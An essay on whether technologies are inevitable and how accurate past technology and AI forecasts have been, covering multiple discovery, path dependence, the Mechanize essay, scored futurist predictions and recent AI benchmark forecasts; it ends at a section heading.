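Germany could close its reactors because it had other ways to generate electricity. Some writers think people rarely have this kind of choice, and that the most important technologies arrive whatever anybody decides. This is a version of technological determinism, the family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. If these writers are right, forecasters can mostly ignore budgets, laws and public opinion, but otherwise they must largely predict what people will do about a technology.

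### Four meanings of "inevitable"

Someone who calls a technology inevitable may mean that it had to appear eventually, that it had to appear around a certain date, that it had to take a certain form, or that most people were bound to use it. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as with video calling. Engineers in several countries built video telephones, so the technology would almost certainly have appeared eventually. AT&T's officials were wrong about the date by decades. Video calling became widely used only once it took the form of a free program on a phone people already owned.

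Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *WIRED*, writes on his blog, The Technium, that every technology is inevitable if it only has to exist once, because sooner or later some "mad tinkerer" will put together almost anything that can be put together. Few of these inventions work well, and many that do work find no buyers. Forecasters usually want to know when a technology will arrive and how many people will use it, but most of the evidence for inevitability is about whether it will exist at all.

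### Multiple discovery

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery or invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, and accounts still differ on who filed first. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium.

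In a 1922 article, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in which people independently made the same discovery or invention, and asked whether inventions are inevitable. They asked, for example, whether the electric railway was not bound to follow once railways and electric motors existed. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern, and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. Kevin Kelly collects much of this evidence in *Convergence*, a chapter of his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*.

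The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases and counted how many people had made each discovery. He found that the counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. The share of possible discoveries that exactly k people make is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!,

where λ is the average number of people who make each one. Kelly takes this pattern as a sign that discoverers are close to interchangeable.

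The same formula estimates how many discoveries only one person made and how many nobody made. Of the 264 multiple discoveries Merton studied closely, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. In a Poisson distribution the ratio of threes to twos is λ/3, so λ is about 0.85. Then 21% of possible discoveries would have two or more discoverers, 36% would have one, and 43% would have none in the period. On these figures, discoveries made once outnumber multiples, contrary to Merton's claim. The fit is rough, though. The formula predicts about two cases with five or more discoverers, but Merton's list has 17, probably because some problems attracted far more researchers than others.

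Merton reasonably replied that the lists miss most multiples because researchers drop a project when someone else publishes first. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists, 62% said that others had anticipated their work at least once. The figure was 64% in a survey of British high-energy physicists. So even if most discoveries are credited to one person, someone else was often close to making the same discovery. Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson thinks someone else would have found relativity without him, but not for at least ten years.

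Patent disputes are weaker evidence of inevitability than they seem. One study found that in 45% of disputes over who was first, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other. But these disputes only arise when two people file for the same invention at about the same time, so the sample leaves out every inventor who had no rival.

Multiple discovery is much weaker evidence about the form a technology will take. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries independently worked out a formula for when a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. They wrote the formula differently, made different assumptions, and attached different importance to it. Only two of the six used it in their experiments, and one of those built the bomb. Historians count 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. Kelly accepts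 that only the general idea of an invention is inevitable, and that each step towards a finished product leaves more room for accident and choice.

### Societies that developed apart

Societies that developed separately offer something closer to an experiment on whether technologies are inevitable. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares the Aztecs with the Spaniards who reached Mexico in 1519. After more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, dyed cotton cloth, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and his co-authors infer that problems often have only one efficient solution.

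Kelly tried to measure the similarity by comparing the order in which 53 prehistoric innovations appeared in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. An archaeologist had traced the innovations to independent origins in the three regions. The correlation between the three sequences was 0.93, where 1 would mean a perfect match. It was 0.85 when he included the Americas, which had 22 of the innovations.

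This result is less impressive than it sounds. The list contains only innovations that arose in all three regions, so it leaves out anything that one society invented and the others never did. Some of the order is also a matter of logic, since nobody can make an axe before learning to make a blade. And the innovations span so much of prehistory that even a loose tendency for simple tools to come before complicated ones would produce a high correlation.

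*Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to Barnett and his co-authors, gives the example of the Aztecs and other Mesoamericans, who put wheels on toys but had no carts, wheelbarrows or potter's wheels, even though the Maya built a paved causeway more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. Mountain terrain and soft ground may explain some of this, but the wheel is still a clear case of a society that had an idea and did not put it to the uses that others did.

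Maas, whose list of abandoned technologies has the same purpose, defends using such cases in *No True Scotland*, a post on his blog criticalmaas. He considers five ways of deciding which societies count as properly technological, such as monumental building or a contribution to the industrial revolution, and finds none of them defensible. Historians also see only what survived. The Kushan empire built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but lightning burned them down. Maas grants that recent history is a better guide to modern technology. His argument is strongest against determinists who cite the Aztecs as evidence of convergence, because they can hardly dismiss the missing carts as too ancient to matter.

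Even a technology that arrives everywhere can arrive very late. For an article in Asterisk, a history enthusiast mapped more than 1,550 technologies and the earlier ones they depended on. Blown glass is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks. The Soviet engineer Oleg Losev made a working light-emitting diode in 1927, and American companies reinvented it in 1962.

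Barnett and his co-authors describe a much shorter delay. They estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4, a large language model, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Delays are probably shorter now because far more people are looking for inventions and they hear about each other's work quickly. But nobody can list the inventions that have been possible for twenty years but no one has thought of. The map in Asterisk doesn't help either, since its author doubts that anyone could use it to predict the next big technology.

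### Competition between those who adopt and those who don't

A technology can exist and still go unused, as the wheel did in Mesoamerica. A well-known argument against determinism is that technology merely opens a door. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, explaining why some technologies spread even to people who don't want them, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

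His mechanism begins with many groups that are free to ignore a new technology. One group becomes richer or better armed by using it. That group can then take customers, territory or people from the others, which have to adopt the technology too or lose their resources to groups that did. After enough rounds, nearly every surviving group uses it, even if most would have preferred that nobody did.

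The pressure on a country to adopt foreign technology depends on whether a stronger rival can reach it. Japan is a standard example. It kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries, and nobody conquered it. Then in the 1850s American warships forced it to open its ports, and within fifteen years its new rulers had begun a rushed programme to catch up with Western industry and weapons. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of how countries take up foreign inventions, mainly argues that this pressure varies with the structure of the international system, which affects how hard states compete and therefore how willing leaders are to speed up adoption.

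The size and speed of the advantage also matter. If a technology raises a country's growth from 2% to 3% a year, after 25 years its economy will be about 28% larger than that of a rival that started with the same size and growth rate but refused the technology. The rival can tolerate that gap for a long time. If growth rises to 10%, the adopter's economy will be more than six times as large, and the rival will probably have adopted the technology long before then.

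Competition in this sense has no effect on technologies that don't make anyone richer or stronger. It also does little to determine a technology's form, because several designs may be good enough to survive. Dafoe thinks broad patterns may be close to inevitable, but that people can still influence how a technology develops, who develops it and what they use it for first.

### Path dependence

Economists call a technology's development path dependent when later outcomes depend on early and possibly accidental events. Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s how this can happen when a product becomes more useful as more people buy it.

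Suppose buyers choose between two designs, A and B. Half of them think A is worth $3 more, and the other half think B is. Each sale also makes that design worth $1 more to every later buyer, because more repair shops and accessories become available. Once A is four sales ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone buys A from then on. The same is true for B. If buyers arrive in random order, one design gets that far ahead after 16 sales on average, and A and B are equally likely to be the one that does.

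The better design can lose. If each sale of B added $2 instead of $1, B would be the better choice in the long run. But A would still win if the first four buyers all happened to prefer it, which has a one-in-sixteen chance of happening.

The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. Early typewriters jammed when neighbouring bars struck in quick succession. According to *Perspectives on Path Dependence*, the layout reduced jams by slowing the typist down. Computers have no bars to jam, but typists had already learned the layout, so manufacturers kept it. The economic historian Paul David made this story famous in 1985.

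Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that nobody had shown QWERTY to be worse. The best-known evidence for the rival Dvorak layout came from a wartime US Navy study in which August Dvorak himself seems to have been involved, and a government test in 1956 found that retraining typists was not worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis also separated three cases. In the first, early events shape the outcome but do no harm. In the second, people regret the outcome but could not have known better. In the third, people could have known better but got stuck with a bad outcome anyway. Only the third shows that a market failed, and they think it is rare because someone could usually make money by fixing it.

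Their reply weakens the claim that markets lock in bad products. But even when two designs are equally good, forecasters still can't tell which one will win. David uses "path dependence" in this broader sense in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, for processes in which early events have permanent effects.

Nuclear power may be a more consequential example than keyboards. The US Navy developed water-cooled reactors for submarines, which gave that design a head start over gas-cooled and other types. France began with gas-cooled reactors but switched to an American water-cooled design around 1970. Nobody knows whether another type would have been cheaper, since engineers have had less experience building and running the others.

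Clancy concludes in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* (2022) that people can probably have a big effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, while the major paradigms tend to show up eventually. The case for contingency is that inventors mostly combine existing components and can explore only a small part of the possible combinations, and that an early lead tends to grow. Just 100 components allow 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million sets of five. The case for inevitability is that most combinations are useless, inventors can look ahead in a way that evolution can't, and different routes can lead to the same facts about nature.

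This view fits the evidence better than either extreme, but it doesn't help forecasters much, because they are usually asked about timing.

### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil go much further than Clancy. They argue that people will invent more or less the same things, in much the same order and by much the same methods, whatever anyone chooses. They conclude that AI that replaces workers will come because it will be more useful than AI that assists them, and that people can only decide whether to hasten it. They have an interest in this conclusion, since they founded Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement.

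Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have held some technologies back. They argue that restraint works when a substitute does about the same job for nearly the same price, or when the advantage would take a long time to arrive. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas. Cloning people would take decades to give a country any edge, so thirty years without it is weak evidence that restraint works more generally. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the effort collapsed within five years.

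The cases of restraint that AI Impacts studied fit this rule well. American utilities had cheap gas, the benefits of geoengineering would be slow and mostly go to other people, and an ordinary vaccine trial gives the same answer as a challenge trial, but takes a few months longer. But Drago objects that the rule would fit almost anything, because it judges whether a technology's advantage was decisive by whether people adopted it. He also notes that the essay's claim narrows from technologies in general to those with overwhelming advantages.

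The rule can still be tested if someone judges what substitutes exist and how quickly the technology gives an advantage before looking at the outcome. Nuclear weapons are the obvious test, since Barnett and his co-authors chose them as their example. Maas lists nuclear weapons programmes that more than thirty states considered or began, and nine states have the weapons today. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The weapons soon appeared, but most countries that might have built them did not. Barnett and his co-authors could reasonably answer that an ally's protection is a substitute for a bomb. But treaties created that substitute, so people can sometimes produce the conditions under which restraint works.

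Silk is another awkward case. China kept the secret of making it from spreading westward for several centuries, though foreign buyers wanted silk badly and had nothing quite like it. Silk gave nobody a military advantage, so Dafoe's mechanism barely applied. The essay's examples of failed controls are real, but they were hand-picked, so they cannot show how often controls fail.

Drago's examples of steering weaken the essay's argument less than he thinks. Governments paid for solar panels long before solar could compete, and for Apollo when there was no market for it. Both cases contradict the claim that technologies arrive in the same order regardless of choice, but they are consistent with the claim that technologies arrive eventually, and the essay allows that people can hasten or delay them. Apollo also suggests that a government can bring a technology forward by decades without being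 able to sustain it.

However, delay can matter a lot. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five American missiles was a false alarm and did not report an attack. A nuclear war that year would have set back most later technologies, even those that were inevitable in the long run. Governments might also learn to cooperate better than they have so far, and past failures of restraint would then be a poor guide.

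The essay is therefore more convincing about whether a very useful technology will exist than about when it will arrive or what form it will take. Its rule on restraint is worth keeping if people apply it in advance.

### Six tests

The arguments on both sides suggest six things to check before calling a technology close to inevitable.

1. *Several independent groups are close to it.* If one group gives up, another will finish.
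2. *Its inputs improve for other reasons.* Progress then continues even when nobody is paying for this particular technology.
3. *Its cost or performance follows a measured trend.* A trend gives some basis for a date.
4. *Many buyers gain at each intermediate step.* The work can pay for itself on the way.
5. *No close substitute exists.* People cannot easily do without it.
6. *Adopters quickly gain over non-adopters.* Those who hesitate come under pressure to follow.

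The first three tests bear mainly on whether and when a technology appears, and the last three on whether it survives and spreads. None of them helps much to predict its form. The tests are drawn from the arguments above and are not an established method, and hindsight influenced both the choice of tests and the scores in the table. Each score applies to the original promise, such as printers replacing moulds, and not to everything the technology can do.

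| Test | 3D printing for mass production | Bitcoin as an inflation hedge | People on the Moon and Mars | Nuclear power | Solar power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several groups close | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs improve anyway | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Measured trend | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Buyers at each step | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| No close substitute | No | No | Partly | No | No |
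| Quick gain for adopters | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |

Bitcoin fails the first test because anyone can copy its code, but no group could create the demand that would make it a hedge. Spaceflight scores "partly" on trend because the cost of reaching orbit has fallen, while the cost of keeping people alive on Mars is unknown. It also scores "partly" on substitutes because robots can do much of the science but can't match the symbolic value of landing people there. Solar panels benefited from silicon that chip makers had already learned to purify for their own products.

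Solar power does best in the table even though coal and gas were good substitutes for it. A substitute lets people avoid adopting a technology only while the substitute stays competitive, and coal and gas eventually stopped being competitive as the price of panels fell. The test on substitutes therefore matters less for a technology with a strong downward cost trend.

More worryingly, the tests would not have told nuclear and solar power apart using only what people knew at the time. In 1967 nuclear power had several countries building reactors, costs that seemed to be falling fast, and dozens of orders from utilities. Solar power in 1980 had several groups working on it, the chip industry's silicon and a falling price, but its only buyers were in niches such as satellites and calculators. Each would have scored three "yes", one "partly" and two "no". The tests separate them clearly in the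 table because nuclear costs later rose, which is what a forecaster in 1967 needed to know. The solar trend was at least longer and more reliable, with more than twenty years of prices behind it.

### Supersonic flight and mRNA vaccines

Two technologies that played no part in choosing the tests give a slightly fairer trial, though their outcomes are just as well known.

Supersonic passenger flight passes the early tests easily. Britain and France built Concorde together, the Soviet Union flew its own supersonic airliner two months before Concorde flew, and Boeing was designing a third until Congress ended its funding in 1971. Air forces were already paying for faster engines. Airliners cruised at about 200 miles per hour in 1936 and 600 in 1958, and the same growth rate would have brought them to roughly 1,500 by 1976. Concorde entered service that year, cruising at about 1,350.

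Concorde fails the tests about use. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so manufacturers could not sell a series of slightly faster, slightly more expensive airliners on the way to supersonic flight. The Boeing 747 was a close substitute that used far less fuel per passenger, and airlines without Concorde lost very little. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. The tests correctly imply that the aircraft would be built but not widely adopted. The case also shows a weakness in the third test, because the trend was in speed, while most passengers chose by price.

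Noise also contributed. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which closed off many routes. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban, so the next few years should give some idea of how much it mattered. Concorde's poor sales on ocean routes suggest that the ban was not the main obstacle.

mRNA vaccines are harder for the tests. They carry genetic instructions that make the body's own cells produce a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system. Researchers had shown in 1990 that mice could make proteins from injected mRNA, and by 2019 at least three companies, CureVac, BioNTech and Moderna, were working on it. Other fields had supplied cheap gene sequencing and the fatty particles that carry the mRNA into cells. So the first two tests gave a "yes". But there was no useful trend, no approved product for anyone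 to buy, and a choice of conventional vaccines for most diseases, and a country that ignored the technology lost nothing. A forecaster would reasonably have expected it to arrive someday and to matter slowly.

Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccine in December 2020, and people received billions of doses over the next two years. The pandemic had changed the answer to the last test from "no" to "yes" within months, because every country wanted a vaccine as soon as possible. No examination of the technology in 2019 could have predicted that change. Forecasters can use the tests to judge whether a technology is ready for a sudden increase in demand, but not to predict the increase.

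The technical details were contingent too. BioNTech and Moderna altered one of the building blocks of the mRNA so that the body would tolerate it better, and their vaccines were about 95% effective in trials. CureVac left it unaltered, and its vaccine was about 48% effective. If all three had made CureVac's choice, people might now remember mRNA as an overhyped idea that failed during the pandemic. Even after its success, how widely people use mRNA still depends on politics. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects, while companies in the US and abroad continued with others.

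## How accurate past technology forecasts have been

A careful forecaster in 2019 would have underestimated mRNA vaccines, and AT&T's officials in 1970 greatly overestimated the Picturephone. Single cases like these can't show how often forecasters are right, but several researchers have scored lists of old predictions for accuracy.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research group, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds to score the list independently. They gave a prediction a 1 or 2 if it had come true, a 3 if it might still come true, and a 4 or 5 if it was wrong. About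 45 of the 100 predictions had an average score of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

The averaging rule affected close cases. If five judges gave a forecast a 2 and three gave it a 3, the average was 2.4 and the forecast was counted as a failure, even though most of the panel thought it had come true. A majority vote might have produced a somewhat different total.

The judges gave their best scores to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst scores to human hibernation, cheap missile defence, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field.

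Albright's explanation is that sustained trends in computing and communications were already visible in 1967. Electronic components had been getting cheaper and better for years, and each improvement made new uses possible. Forecasts of human hibernation had no such trend to extend, because nobody had made a person hibernate for even a few hours. The explanation is plausible, but nuclear power and supersonic airliners showed that a visible trend was not enough to make a forecast accurate. The computing forecasts were also easier to satisfy, since "pervasive business use of computers" could describe many different levels of use.

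Muehlhauser (2017) accepted Albright's scoring and asked whether 45% is a good result. He found it hard to tell, because nobody in 1967 had asked other experts how likely the same 100 innovations were. Without such a baseline, it is unclear whether a correct forecast showed unusual insight or predicted something that was already obvious.

The evidence of overconfidence is clearer. Kahn and Wiener wrote that one could find a responsible opinion supporting a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. They may have meant only that most of the items had perhaps a 65% to 90% chance. But they also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, for which they would have accepted odds between five to one against and five to one on (17% to 83%). Muehlhauser infers from this that they gave every item on the main list more than 83%. He may be reading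 a loosely worded book too exactly, but even at 65% each, they should have expected about 65 successes.

### Four hundred forecasts from sixteen reports

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, tested a larger set for Open Philanthropy. Analysts took 769 forecasts, all looking at least ten years ahead, from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. They looked for two independent sources on whether and when each event had happened, and a senior analyst checked the result. They could determine the outcome of 435 forecasts, relying on a single authoritative source for 15% of them, and used 423 in the statistics.

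A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, where the length is the time between making the forecast and that date. For example, a 1990 forecast that something would happen in 2000 succeeded if it happened between 1997 and 2003. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

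| Method | Forecasts | Success rate | Reports using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 78 | 49% | 3 |
| Judging a trend without figures | 36 | 42% | 1 |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% | 4 |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 1 |

Mullins concludes that every method beats a guess, but the test doesn't show this for expert opinion. It assumed that a method was at least as good as guessing and looked for strong evidence that it was worse. The experts' 17% was below the 21% for guessing, but the gap could be due to chance, so the test didn't reject the assumption. The other four methods in the table clearly beat guessing.

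The ranking of methods is less reliable than it looks in the table. Almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, which may have been unusually bad. Some of its predictions were hard to interpret. For example, it predicted a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although armies had used bazookas since 1942. The three reports that extended measured trends had success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%, so success rates varied more among reports using the same method than among most of the methods.

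Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, close to the 41% for population forecasts. Economic forecasts did worst, with 17 successes out of 91. Kahn and Wiener's book was one of the 16 reports, and 12 of the 32 forecasts checked from it (38%) succeeded. That is not far from Albright's 45%, even though the rules and the selection of forecasts were different.

Forecasts made more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often (37%) as those made exactly ten years ahead (34%). This is partly because the allowed error was 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. The similar success rates therefore don't mean that the longer forecasts were as precise.

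Mullins also found that events came early about as often as late, but this finding covers only the 236 events in the sample with a known date. If someone forecast an event by 1990 and it still hasn't happened, the forecast was too optimistic, but the average error doesn't include it. The analysis also excluded 12 forecasts with errors of more than 23 years. The result is therefore weak evidence against a general bias towards optimism.

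Open Philanthropy had chosen the reports partly for their analytical rigour, and over 40% of the usable forecasts could not be verified. The success rates probably describe serious official forecasting better than they describe the promises of inventors and investors.

### Are futurists fine or hopeless?

The people who make the boldest predictions rarely write official reports. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted to know whether their record was bad enough to justify ignoring long-range forecasts of AI. He asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Because all three were famous for their stories, choosing them did not favor people known for predictions that came true.

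Arb collected about a third of the three writers' nonfiction and sorted the predictions into three groups: right, wrong, and ambiguous or near miss. Karnofsky left the ambiguous predictions and near misses out of his success rates, but in the final column they count as wrong. All the predictions were made at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Rate if the unclear ones were wrong |
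|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to read documents. He wrongly expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky found Asimov's correct predictions impressive, Clarke's somewhat less so, and Heinlein's record poor. He called the overall record mediocre but far from hopeless.

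The programmer Dan Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the business author Patrick Dixon 10%, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3% in the part of his 1997 book that Luu read. Most of the others had made predictions too vague or too far in the future to score.

The two studies cover different people, so they could both be right. Someone usually gets onto a list of futurists by promising large changes, while many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would be unexciting. But both authors also discuss Kurzweil, and the estimates of his accuracy show how much the scoring matters:

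- A business partner of Kurzweil's claimed 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct".
- Luu scored the Wikipedia list cited in support of that claim and found 4 of 59 correct.
- Karnofsky used volunteers' ratings of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. For 2009, true and false were about equal if "weakly true" counted as true and "weakly false" as false. For 2019, false outnumbered true by almost three to one.
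- Luu averaged the ratings for each of the 105 predictions about 2019. Only three averages rounded to "true", which is 3%.

The 3% figure understates the predictions' accuracy, because averages of several people's ratings rarely end up at either end of a scale. Only 32 of the 105 averages were close to "false", and most were somewhere in between.

Luu's better objection is that Arb gave credit for a statement that something "may well" happen, which nothing could have proved wrong, and for several predictions that an existing trend would become more important. Luu would not have counted these. Leaving them out would lower the three writers' rates, though nobody has worked out by how much.

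Strict scoring is right for judging hype, because people who act on a dated promise lose out if the date is wrong. Near misses help show whether someone understood the direction of change, and Luu agrees that they are worth scoring separately. Neither study provides much evidence about bold, dated forecasts of what a technology will be able to do. Of the 458 predictions in the table, only 25 were difficult, about technology and clearly dated. Eleven of these were right, seven wrong and seven unclear. Excluding the unclear ones, 61% were right, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be 40% or 80%.

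Karnofsky argues that forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than Asimov's, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them and state their probabilities. Luu replies that this helps only if the probabilities come from knowledge of the subject. In one model Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing became, and Luu thinks there was little basis for the model's estimate of that price drop. The extra work is still useful because it lets critics find the weak assumption, and Asimov seldom gave them as much to examine.

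Luu also looked for people with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his 2004 predictions right, and Microsoft staff foresaw the importance of the web browser in detail in internal memos from the 1990s. These forecasters knew their subjects well, while the futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas to everything. Luu chose these examples from memory, so they are weaker evidence than the independent list. Inside knowledge also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Steve Ballmer, while head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

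Dixon's forecast of telephone lines shows again that demand is harder to predict than cost. He correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead.

### AI's early promises

In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. The leader of the Georgetown team suggested that machines might be translating important technical material within five years, perhaps three. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding stopped.

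Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He had some evidence that machines could reason, because a program he helped write in the 1950s had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of a standard work on logic. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years later than they had forecast.

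The mathematician James Lighthill explained one reason for the disappointment with AI in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. Many programs searched through possible sequences of steps. If there are ten choices at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 sequences, but a twenty-step problem has 100 billion billion. A program could do well on a small demonstration and be useless on a problem only a few times longer.

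After Lighthill's report, Britain ended support for AI research at all but a few universities. The US military's research agency also cut its AI funding in the mid-1970s. This was the first AI winter. The second began in the late 1980s, after companies had spent heavily on "expert systems", programs that followed rules collected from human specialists. The rules were expensive to keep up to date, and the market for the special computers that ran many of these systems collapsed in 1987. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government effort to build intelligent computers, ended in 1992 without meeting its most ambitious goals.

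These early forecasts are famous partly because they were so wrong, and therefore do not show what the average researcher expected. They are still good evidence that leading experts can be badly wrong about their own field. These experts were wrong partly because they had seen machines succeed at tasks that people find hard.

### Recent forecasts that were too slow

More recently, experts have often made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, both underestimated how well AI models would score on benchmarks, which are standard tests. For the MATH benchmark of competition problems, the forecast for June 2022 was about 13%, and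 a model reached 50%. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

A larger tournament in 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters, gave similar results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts gave an average probability of 25% to what happened on four questions about AI, and superforecasters gave 10%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

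It is fairer to treat the superforecasters' four errors as closer to one large error than to four separate ones, because faster progress in language models would raise all four results together. Multiplying their four probabilities gives about 3 in 100,000, but this assumes the questions were independent and so overstates how surprising the failure was.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate every new technology. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend. Simple formulas have worked well for forecasting costs too.

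The error continued after these results were public. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, almost five years earlier than forecast. The sample is small, since the set appears to have had only 15 problems. That would mean GPT-5.2 solved five, when the median expert had expected the best model to solve about two in 2026.

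### Recent forecasts that were about right, or too fast

Forecasters who expect AI to advance quickly have been more accurate about benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who forecast that year's results. Half of them expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
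| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The underestimate of revenue is the most striking error, because revenue reflects what customers pay and not only what models can do on a test. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that revenue also grew almost fivefold in the year, when many forecasters expected it to double or triple. Forecasters overestimated public concern, however. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

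*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over the work of improving AI during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by the same authors, compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and finds that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that rate, a change that takes 12 months in the scenario would take about 18.

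The figure depends on how one combines the predictions. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives 58–66% when the predictions are grouped into categories, but an average of 75% and a median of 84% when each counts separately. The authors think the lower figures are the better indicator and, to their credit, led with them.

The AI Futures Project says it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, partly because it made the estimate before a trial by the research group METR found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. Benchmarks could not have revealed this slowdown, because they measure what a model does alone, not how much time it saves its user.

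In other scorecards, people judge their own forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, counts 33 of its 69 short-range predictions since 2018 as correct and 13 as partly correct. A forum post, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track and one as clearly wrong, and leaves the other four undecided.

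Most of these tests looked only a year or a few years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who did well on the short-range questions in the 2022 tournament did not agree about the long-range risks from AI and other threats. The correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of those risks was close to zero, though only 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by then.

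## How AI compares with the technologies that stalled

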